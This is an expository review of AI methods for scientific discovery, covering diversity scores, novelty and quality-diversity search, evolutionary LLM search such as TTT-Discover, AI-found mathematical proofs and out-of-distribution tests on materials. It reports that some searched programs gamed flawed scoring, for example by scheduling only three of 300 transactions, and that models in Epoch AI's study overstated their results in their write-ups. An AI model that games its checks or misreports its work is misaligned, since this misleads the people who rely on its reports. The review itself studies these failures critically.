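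A simpler measure, the average dissimilarity of all pairs, does not capture some kinds of variety. For example, say items have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. A set made up equally of blue squares and red circles then has an average dissimilarity of 0.5. Adding red squares and blue circles, so that the set has four equally common kinds instead of two, leaves that average unchanged but raises the Vendi Score from 2 to 2.83.

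How much a rare item should count is a matter of choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of scores that give rare items different weights. For the diamonds and squares, the version of order 0.1 gives 1.90, close to the 2 it would give if the two kinds were equally common. The version of infinite order gives 1.11 and is the most sensitive to duplicates.

The score can also be used to define information gain. *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) measures a learner's uncertainty by the logarithm of the Vendi Score of the answers it still considers possible. Suppose that two equally probable answers remain. Finding out which is right yields 0.69 nats if they are completely different but only 0.33 if their similarity is 0.8. Ordinary information gain would be 0.69 nats in both cases because it ignores similarity.

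None of these scores measures the quality of the items. Friedman and Dieng recommend using theirs alongside a measure of quality, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) combines diversity and quality in a single score.

### A search for porous crystals

Metal–organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules join nodes that contain metal. By some estimates there are at least a trillion possible designs. In *Diversity-driven, efficient exploration of a MOF design space to optimize MOF properties*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for frameworks that could store ammonia. They wanted several different candidates because the one with the best predicted performance might be impossible to make, or the prediction might be wrong.

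Their similarity function gives equal weight to the nodes, the linkers, the overall properties of the pores and the distribution of pore sizes. The search starts by simulating two random frameworks and then repeats these steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far.
2. It selects the framework with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu + 2\sigma$ (the predicted performance plus twice the uncertainty).
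3. It sets aside the 10% of remaining frameworks that would add least to the Vendi Score of those already tested.
4. It fills the rest of the batch with the highest values of $\mu + 2\sigma$ among the frameworks that are left.
5. It simulates the whole batch and returns the frameworks it had set aside to the database.

Liu and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 frameworks with three goals: storing ammonia, removing it from a reactor and capturing it from air. They ran the search ten times for each goal, with 100 simulations per run. It found better frameworks than random search. On average it also did at least as well as the same search without step 3, but the two ranges of results overlapped. The gain was clearest for capturing ammonia from air. For that goal, a Gaussian process trained on the 1,000 frameworks predicted performance no better than a constant guess, so diversity may help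 most when predictions are poor.

Step 3 consistently made the tested frameworks more diverse. But random search usually had the highest Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, and its best framework was still worse than the best one found by every other method. Diversity was useful here only when combined with a prediction of quality.

The full search covered about 10,000 frameworks and simulated about 400 of them. Its best candidate had a predicted capacity of 29.3 millimoles of ammonia per gram, compared with about 23 for the best of 1,000 random picks. The best value hardly changed after the first 80 simulations, but the average of the top 20 kept rising, and so did the Vendi Score. Of those 20, chemists had already made 12 for other purposes, and the other 8 existed only as designs.

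Dieng, who worked on the study, writes that optimising the Vendi Score found frameworks that standard search methods missed. The full search supports this only in comparison with random search, because it was run only once and the team did not run the version without step 3 on the whole database. The capacities are also simulated.

### Novelty search

An older line of work used no measure of quality. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) addresses *deceptive* problems, where getting closer to the goal leads into a dead end. Its example is a finger trap, which tightens when pulled, so escaping starts with pushing the fingers further in.

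Their *novelty search* is an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to the candidates it has selected. It ignores the goal and selects those that behave differently from earlier ones. If $x$ is a candidate's behaviour and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past discoveries, its novelty is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

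Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. They defined a network's behaviour as the place where the robot stopped. On the harder of two mazes, selecting the networks that came closest to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and selecting at random solved it in 4. Novelty search, which selected the networks whose behaviour differed most from that of other networks, solved it in 39. Once the robot had stopped in every easily reached place, a network could score well for novelty only by getting further through the maze.

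This works when it is practical to run many trials. On average, the successful runs took about 35,000 trials, which is far too many if each one is a laboratory experiment. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) reduces the number by using a Gaussian process to predict outcomes. It draws one plausible function from the Gaussian process, as in Thompson sampling, and tries the input whose outcome under that function is furthest from earlier outcomes. In three databases of metal–organic frameworks, with gas uptake divided into bands, it needed at most a few hundred trials to find examples in every band. It was also the only method tested that solved a deceptive maze in all 20 runs.

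### Keeping the best of each kind

Engineers usually want designs that are good as well as varied, so *quality-diversity* methods look for the best candidate of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known one, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing height and weight into ten bands each gives a map of 100 cells. The program takes a random robot from the map, changes it slightly, and measures the speed, height and weight of the result. It keeps the new robot if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower one.

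A slow robot can therefore survive if nothing of its size is faster, and its descendants may become the fastest in other cells. Mouret and Clune report that this often produced a better overall winner than searching directly for the best design, though they call their experiments preliminary. The map also limits the pursuit of novelty for its own sake, because a useless robot keeps its place only until a better one of the same size appears. If speed measurements are noisy, however, a cell may keep a robot whose measured speed was too high by chance instead of the one that is actually fastest.

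### Varied answers from a language model

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure diversity in the hidden states of the language model itself. They average the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and compress the result to a vector $h$ of 512 numbers. If the answers chosen so far have vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the *elliptical bonus* for another answer is

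$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j h_j^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The name comes from the fact that vectors with equal bonuses form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. With $\lambda = 1$, every vector of length 1 starts with a bonus of 1. After one choice, the bonus falls to 1/2 in that direction and stays at 1 in perpendicular directions. After ten choices in the same direction, it is 1/11 there. In linear regression, the same expression limits how wrong a prediction at $h$ can be after training on the earlier vectors, so this measure of diversity is also a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

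The first use of the bonus was to decide which answers to send to a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct:

1. The model writes a large pool of answers to one problem, usually 6,400.
2. The selection program picks one of them at random.
3. It calculates the bonus of every answer in the pool and picks the highest.
4. It updates $\Sigma$ and repeats step 3 until it has as many answers as the verifier can check.

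Tuyls and colleagues measured the average number of answers the verifier had to check before finding a correct one. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, choosing by the bonus improved this figure by more than 50% over choosing at random on four of five tasks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, short Python programs and a number puzzle. The method saves checks but not computation, because the model still has to write the whole pool, so it is most attractive where each check takes a lot of time or money. On protein sequences, it reduced the average number of checks from 240.3 to 6.7. Those checks used confidence scores from a program that predicts protein structure, and no laboratory confirmed that the proteins would fold.

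Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus in training. They added a multiple of it to the verifier's reward, comparing each answer with the others in its group. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With 80 attempts per problem, it was as likely to find a correct answer as the same model was with 256 attempts after standard training. A rival method that rewards correct but unlikely answers did slightly better up to 64 attempts and worse after that. There is a separate dispute about whether such training gives a model new abilities.

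### Noise and the choice of representation

If diversity were the only objective, random noise would count as a nearly perfect discovery. Consider 100 frames of television static, each with 10,000 black or white pixels, and define the similarity of two frames as the share of pixels that match minus the share that differ. Any two frames match in about half their pixels, so their similarity is close to 0 and the Vendi Score is about 99.5 out of a possible 100.

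Advocates of diversity reply that the score depends on the space in which one measures difference. Suppose each frame is described only by its average brightness, from 0 to 1, and the similarity between two frames falls to 0.61 when their brightness differs by 0.1. Every frame of static is almost exactly half white, so the same 100 frames now score about 1.02. Equal numbers of pictures of three rooms, with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, score 3.0. This representation distinguishes the rooms but not the frames of static, though it would also treat two different rooms with the same average brightness as one.

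Real representations involve the same trade-off. *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026) compares molecules using a sorted list of the distances between all pairs of atoms. Rotating a molecule changes the coordinates of its atoms but not these distances, so a rotated copy adds no diversity. But the distances are also identical for mirror-image molecules, which can have very different effects in the body.

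Novelty search also depends on the surroundings. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of their maze's outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now always stop somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Describing behaviour in more detail did much less harm. With the walls in place, novelty search still worked when they recorded 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only the last. Lehman and Stanley advise treating behaviours as identical if they differ only in ways unrelated to the goal.

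Measurements can also introduce noise. If a measurement has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit, two tests of the same material differ by 1.13 units on average, and novelty search would reward the difference. Tang and colleagues therefore compare new candidates with the Gaussian process's estimates of earlier outcomes instead of the raw measurements. This reduces the effect of random errors, but the search can still reward real differences that are unimportant.

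The reply to the noise objection is sound, but rewarding diversity still requires deciding which differences matter, and in an unfamiliar region that decision is another assumption about structure. Tuyls and colleagues use the language model's hidden states to measure differences. The strongest models almost always benefited from the diversity bonus, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states represent the problems less well.

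The bonus also failed when Tuyls and colleagues raised the model's *temperature*, which makes unlikely words more common. They suspect that the resulting text was incoherent, and so looked new without being correct. A rough calculation shows how incoherent text could keep earning a high bonus. Suppose that sensible answers vary in only 5 of the 512 dimensions and incoherent ones vary in all of them, with every vector of length 1 and $\lambda = 1$. After 100 sensible answers, another sensible one has a bonus of about 0.05, whereas after 100 incoherent answers, another incoherent one still has a bonus of about 0.9. When Tuyls and colleagues kept the same high temperature but excluded words that were much less likely than the model's first choice, selecting by the bonus again beat selecting at random.

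## The view that discovery comes from trying many things and testing them

Incoherent text fails a verifier's check even if it looks new. Some researchers therefore test candidates instead of predicting which will work, and build on those that do well. A candidate that turns out to be noise wastes only the effort of generating and testing it.

### Sutton's three steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a general case for this view in a June 2026 speech. He began with an old joke about a research paper whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. He thinks the joke fits most generative AI, according to The Decoder's article *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. A model's good output is usually good because it resembles the human work the model learned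 from, and the model has no way to test whether truly new output improves on that work.

Sutton describes discovery as three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. He sees the same steps in biological evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. Pure generative AI can vary its output but mainly lacks evaluation, so a valuable new idea that nobody recognises "flickers away and is lost". A person can supply the evaluation by picking the best of several images, or it can come from a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs.

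One objection is that language models already meet this description. During training, they attempt problems with checkable answers and developers reinforce the attempts that pass, which covers all three steps. Coding agents also test their programs as they work. Sutton accepts at least part of this objection, because he lists Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code among the systems capable of "true discovery". His criticism applies to models that do not evaluate their output while they run. That makes it easier to defend, but it hardly applies to models with tests and tools.

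The joke's contrast is also too sharp. A model can take every part of an answer from its training data and still combine the parts in a way that is both new and good. To do this, it needs a way to pick out the few combinations that work.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a language model with automatic tests. The user supplies a description of the problem and a program that scores solutions. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe this kind of search as a loop:

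1. The system picks an earlier solution from an archive. It favours high scores but sometimes takes a low-scoring solution.
2. It writes a prompt that contains this solution and notes from past attempts, and a language model proposes a new version.
3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. The system adds the result to the archive, where later attempts can build on it.

People call this *evolutionary search*, because designers usually base the rules for choosing and combining solutions on mutation, crossover and fitness.

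One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was the Erdős overlap problem. The task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size, $A$ and $B$, and subtract each member of $B$ from each member of $A$, so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give no difference more than once. As $n$ grows, the lowest achievable count for the most common difference, divided by $n$, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. Every good construction gives an upper bound on this constant. The best human bound was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924.

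### Training on the problem at hand

The language model in AlphaEvolve never changes, so anything learned about a problem during the search must fit into the next prompt. TTT-Discover, which UG-TTT and CURIO extend, also trains the model on its own scored attempts. Most reinforcement learning aims to produce a model that does well on average over many future tasks, but a search for a discovery needs only one solution that beats the best one known, and the model doesn't have to be useful for anything else. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore changed the training objective and added a rule for choosing which solution to build on.

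Ordinary training raises the average reward $R$ of the model's attempts. For each starting solution, TTT-Discover instead raises

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that a cautious approach always earns 0.6, while a bold one earns 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0.4 in the rest. The bold approach has the lower average, 0.46. But with $\beta = 10$, $J_\beta/\beta$ is 0.60 for the cautious approach and 0.77 for the bold one, so training favours the bold one. With $\beta = 2$, the bold approach gets only 0.50 and the cautious one wins.

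The weight of an attempt is $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over its group. With $\beta = 10$, if one attempt in a group of ten earns 1 and the other nine earn 0.4, the first has a weight of 9.8 and each of the others has about 0.02. A high $\beta$ makes training unstable early on, but a low one leaves almost nothing to learn from later, when the improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets $\beta$ separately for each starting solution, by limiting how far the weights can shift the model's choices.

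To choose which earlier solution $s$ to extend, it looks for the highest value of

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the best reward from any attempt starting at $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if there have been none. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, $n(s)$ is the number of times the search has extended $s$ or its descendants, $T$ is the total number of extensions, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. As in an upper confidence bound, the second term favours solutions that the search has rarely extended.

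With $c = 1$ and $T = 99$, a solution with $Q = 0.9$ and $P = 0.03$ that the search has extended 49 times scores $0.9 + 0.006 = 0.906$. An untried solution with $Q = 0.8$ and $P = 0.02$ scores $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$, so the search extends it next. If the best result from that extension is again 0.8, the second solution's score drops to about 0.90 and the search returns to the first.

### Results of TTT-Discover

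Each run had 50 training steps. In each step, the model made 64 attempts to extend each of eight earlier solutions. A run therefore made 25,600 attempts in total and cost about $500. The model was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. The table compares the results with those of the same model making 25,600 independent attempts without training or an archive.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
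|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 graphics chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

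TTT-Discover set a record on four of these five problems. On the Erdős problem, it improved AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved the human bound, although independent attempts also beat AlphaEvolve. It did not beat the best human entry in a second competition for graphics-chip programs.

On a benchmark for removing noise from measurements of single cells, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best published method. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 with the same number of attempts. This kind of search improves whatever the scoring program measures, and Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, warned that better scores on such benchmarks may not lead to new biological insights.

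Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for the H100 program. Independent attempts produced a program that took 5,352 microseconds, and training without the archive barely improved on that, at 5,274. Using the archive without training cut the time to 2,061. Adding training that raised the average reward cut this only to 1,986, while the full method reached 1,203. On this problem, keeping and extending good solutions made the most difference, and training helped much only when it favoured the best result. These figures come from one task, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning could have helped the weaker versions.

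The method needs a reward that rises with small improvements. If every failed attempt scores zero, the search has no better solution to extend and nothing to train on until the first success.

### Counting the cost in tokens

Comparisons between search methods usually give each method the same number of attempts. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) showed that this favours evolutionary search. They examined 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Evolutionary attempts used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method, because their prompts contain an earlier program and part of the archive. Independent attempts, which start from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000.

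With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts as evolutionary search. Under this condition, evolutionary search won by 5% or less, or not at all, in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones, whereas on the other four tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. Their comparison ended while evolutionary search was still improving and independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so longer runs would probably have favoured evolutionary search more.

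TTT-Discover's advantage over independent attempts on the H100 program is much too large to be erased by shortening the prompts and using the saved tokens for more attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that the prompt makes up only about 3,000 of the 19,000 tokens in an average attempt, so shorter prompts would not allow many more. But the token count leaves out the compute used for training.

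Oved and colleagues also reran the winning programs and found that some had exploited flaws in the scoring. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the top program scored five times as high as the best independent attempt by scheduling only three of them. The scoring program didn't check that every transaction was scheduled. Once the researchers required complete schedules, the same method's advantage fell from 406% to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all left out transactions.

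A search that tries more candidates is more likely to find flaws in the scoring program. If one candidate in a thousand exploits such a flaw, a search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including an exploit, and a search of 8,000 is practically certain to include one. When the search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, it selects the exploits and spreads them to later attempts.

### Learning without retraining the whole model

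Training a large model on every problem takes a lot of computation, and two studies from October 2026 tried to get the same benefit with less. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained only a small model, which suggests in plain language how to change an earlier solution. A larger model with frozen weights then writes the program. Because only the suggestions have to improve, training takes less memory and computation.

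This system, Guidance-TTT, scored 91.89 on a task about packing irregular shapes, compared with 89.10 for the best human program and 83.72 for TTT-Discover. But Guidance-TTT used GLM-5.2 as its frozen model, while TTT-Discover used gpt-oss-120b. When both used gpt-oss-120b to write the programs, Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 at about 58% lower cost. Most of its lead over TTT-Discover therefore comes from the stronger model, and the method's contribution is to make such a model affordable to use. However, Guidance-TTT also beat OpenEvolve, which scored 78.36 with GLM-5.2.

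Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, trained no model at all. Their method, TTME, keeps two sets of written notes. One records practical lessons from failed and successful programs, and the other describes the ideas behind changes that raised the score. The language model updates both and reads them before new attempts. With TTT-Discover's archive and gpt-oss-120b, the notes did better than training on all three problems tested:

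| Problem | Neither | Training | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |

TTME needed 83% to 85% less computation than training and about half the time. The figures for training come from the original TTT-Discover paper instead of new runs, and the differences in results between notes and training are small enough to be luck. The saving in computation is more convincing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training gave no advantage on the first autocorrelation problem. The results suggest that a search should learn from its tests, but it may not matter much whether the lessons are stored in the model's weights or in its prompt.

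### Checked proofs in mathematics

A proof is either valid or not, so a search for one lacks the gradual rewards that TTT-Discover needs. AI systems nevertheless proved several well-known theorems in 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges that visits no point twice, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect two parts of the graph. The conjecture states that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. In a tetrahedron, for example, the four triangular faces form such a list, because each edge borders two of them.

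News reports called the problem 50 years old, but Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture in 1948*, cites a letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte that makes it at least 80. The proof is short. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, presents it in a form meant for advanced undergraduates:

1. It is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which three edges meet at every point and no removal of two edges disconnects the graph.
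2. By a theorem that François Jaeger proved in the 1970s, one can label each edge with three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels at every point add up to 000 without carrying.
3. The eight possible labels also serve as colours. Each edge gets two colours in such a way that every colour appears an even number of times at every point. If the labels at a point are 001, 010 and 011, the first edge can get the colours 010 and 011, the second 001 and 011, and the third 001 and 010.
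4. The edges of any one colour then split into cycles. Since each edge has two colours, the cycles cover it exactly twice.

Step 3 is the difficult step because the two ends of an edge may require different pairs of colours. One can add a fixed label to all the colours at a point, and the proof uses linear algebra to show that some choice of these labels always gives the two ends of every edge the same pair.

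OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* let the model use up to 64 parallel agents to search for a proof and told it to assume that one existed. The agents were to start from very different approaches, and most were not to know which approach was currently favoured. If too many converged on one idea, the model had to redirect some of them. Other agents were to check every candidate proof for specific errors, such as circular reasoning. The prompt required at least eight hours of work before giving up, but according to The Decoder's report, the model needed just under one.

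The search relied on deliberate variety as well as testing. OpenAI published no comparison with a simpler prompt, so it is unclear how much these instructions helped.

The checks after the search were stricter. Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cites OpenAI's Lean version of the theorem, completed on July 9. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another Lean version, which is 5,713 lines long and takes three classical theorems as given. Graph theorists also worked through the argument by hand, including Oum and Geelen in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026).

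Formal checking can catch errors that AI reviewers miss. During work on *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating the paper into Lean. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in two arguments, although several independent AI reviews had found nothing wrong. The model then repaired the gaps.

Two more results followed in November. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed a check in Lean, as Gil Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's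 size. This result was tested by human reading. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

How far these results lie outside the training data is debatable. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, writes that the cycle double cover proof combined known methods and needed few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from working on it, and he expects AI to find more easy proofs of supposedly hard conjectures. But the combination of methods was new, and mathematicians had looked for a proof for decades. If the methods were familiar, that supports the idea that testing many combinations can lead to discoveries without any single major new idea.

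### Less success in AI research

Similar models did much worse when they had to improve machine learning itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

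In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

One training method and two research questions are a small sample. Still, the models in Epoch AI's study could vary their ideas, run experiments and keep what worked, so Sutton's three steps do not guarantee a discovery. Part of the reason is probably that testing a training method means training a model, which limits the number of trials. Random differences between runs can also hide a small improvement. The overstated write-ups suggest that weak evaluation is another problem. If a mathematical agent overstates its result, its proof will fail in Lean, but no comparable program checks the conclusions of a research paper.

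### The size of the haystack

Anandkumar objects that generating ever more ideas makes the haystack bigger without making the needle easier to find. A calculation supports her where tests are expensive. If one proposed material in 10,000 works and each laboratory test costs $1,000, finding one that works costs $10 million on average. A generator that makes ten times as many proposals of the same quality doesn't change that figure. Only better proposals or cheaper tests, including reliable substitutes for laboratory tests, would lower it.

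In mathematics and programming, a computer can try enough candidates to find a rare solution. TTT-Discover's attempts cost about two cents each, so at a success rate of one in 10,000, a working solution would cost about $200. This argument is convincing for problems with fast and reliable tests, but it does not carry over to drugs or new materials.

A search's success rate matters, but developers rarely publish it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI reported ten new proofs at under $2,000 each without saying how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it had tried 100 problems, each proof would have cost up to $20,000, including the failed attempts. That would still be cheap for problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for a decade, but the search would have failed on 90% of the problems it tried.

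## How far do trained models generalise beyond their data?

The better a model predicts results, the fewer candidates a search has to test. Some people assume structure and expect good predictions wherever it holds, even far from the data, while others rely on trial and testing and put little trust in any prediction. Experiments seem to support both views, since some models do almost as well on unfamiliar data as on familiar data and others fail after a tiny change. But tests labelled "out-of-distribution" vary widely in how far they are from the training data, so a result is hard to interpret unless that distance is known.

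### Image benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares training methods meant to help models classify unfamiliar kinds of image. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections of images, each divided into domains. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on all the domains but one and then classifies images from the one left out. When every method had the same network and the same amount of tuning, none of them, including invariant risk minimisation, beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

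Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a bell-curve scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, many different models fell close to a straight line. If the line has a slope of 1 and lies half a unit below the line of equal accuracy, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 78% on unfamiliar data, and one with 95% gets 87%. If this pattern holds, the best way to prepare a model for unfamiliar data is to improve its accuracy on familiar data.

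Most of these tests used data fairly similar to the training data. Many used new photographs gathered in much the same way as the old ones, or photographs of the same animal species at other camera sites. DomainBed's larger networks had also already trained on more than a million ordinary photographs. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for tissue images from a new hospital and for some artificial distortions.

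Two papers from 2025 explain part of the pattern. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that, unlike the coloured-digit experiment, many benchmarks never reverse the misleading clues a model may have learned, so a model that relies on them is not penalised. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* searched for and found groups of images in standard benchmarks on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. The search was designed to find such groups, so it does not show how often a user will meet one.

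### Seven hundred tests on materials

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) measured how far such tests really go beyond the training data. They trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy that its elements absorb or release when they combine. In each of more than 700 tests, they removed one group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a particular symmetry, and tested the model on that group. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average.

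Most of the tests were easy. In a database of 146,000 materials, a graph neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of training, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. Most of the models describe an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so an element left out still resembles some in the training data. A language model that treated each element's symbol as a separate word lacked this information, and it did worst in most of these tests.

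Li and colleagues used the model's representation of each material, the list of numbers the model converts it into, to find out which test materials really differed from the training data. They compressed these lists to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. They counted a test material as outside the training domain if that density was below a certain threshold.

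| Materials left out of training | Share inside the training domain |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth period | 93% |
| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

By this measure, success on materials with five or more elements is mostly interpolation, although Merchant and colleagues presented it as an ability that emerges in large models. For oxygen, predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9 for the few compounds inside the domain and close to 0 for those outside it.

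The hard cases also did not follow the pattern that Miller and colleagues had found. The models ranked much as they did on familiar data when the missing group was a type of crystal structure. But when it was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, a random forest, the least accurate model on familiar data, came first or second. The average error on hydrogen compounds also rose fivefold as the training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to a million materials.

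This is good evidence that many OOD tests are easier than they look, but the measure is rough. Compressing a representation to two dimensions distorts distances, and density tracked error only on average. A model with a low score can also still be useful. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a 0.9 correlation with the true values, so it could still have ranked the candidates.

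### Energies beyond the known range

A chemist looking for a record-breaking material needs predictions outside the range of known values. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, argue that the usual training method works against this. Fine-tuning a whole network on one property ties its features to the values in the training set, and its predictions then cluster within that range. Their alternative, developed at the University of Tokyo, separates the two jobs:

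1. Three graph networks, already trained on molecules that stick to surfaces, convert each crystal into lists of numbers. Their weights stay frozen.
2. The program joins the three lists and rescales them.
3. A simple regression model, usually support vector regression, learns to predict the property from the combined list.

They compared this with one of the three networks, fine-tuned in the usual way. The first four tests in the table used 9,024 layered compounds, each a host crystal with another element between its layers. In the last two, the models trained on alloys from the 2018 version of a database and predicted the energies of alloys that appeared only in the 2021 version. Errors are root-mean-square values in electronvolts per atom.

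| Test | Frozen networks plus regression | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of compounds | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| New host crystals | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| New hosts, some with extreme energies | 0.199 | 0.308 |
| Newer alloys, energies inside the training range | 0.151 | 0.332 |
| Newer alloys, energies above the training range | 0.881 | 2.778 |

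Two models with nearly equal errors on familiar compounds thus differed by almost a factor of two once the energies left the training range.

The alloys went furthest beyond the training data. Training energies ran from −1.09 to 1.575, and the highest test energy was 4.416, which exceeded the top of that range by more than the range's full width. But only about 9% of the test alloys can have been outside the range, given the published errors inside it, outside it and overall. In the fourth test, one extreme compound was enough to put every compound with the same host into the test set, whatever their energies.

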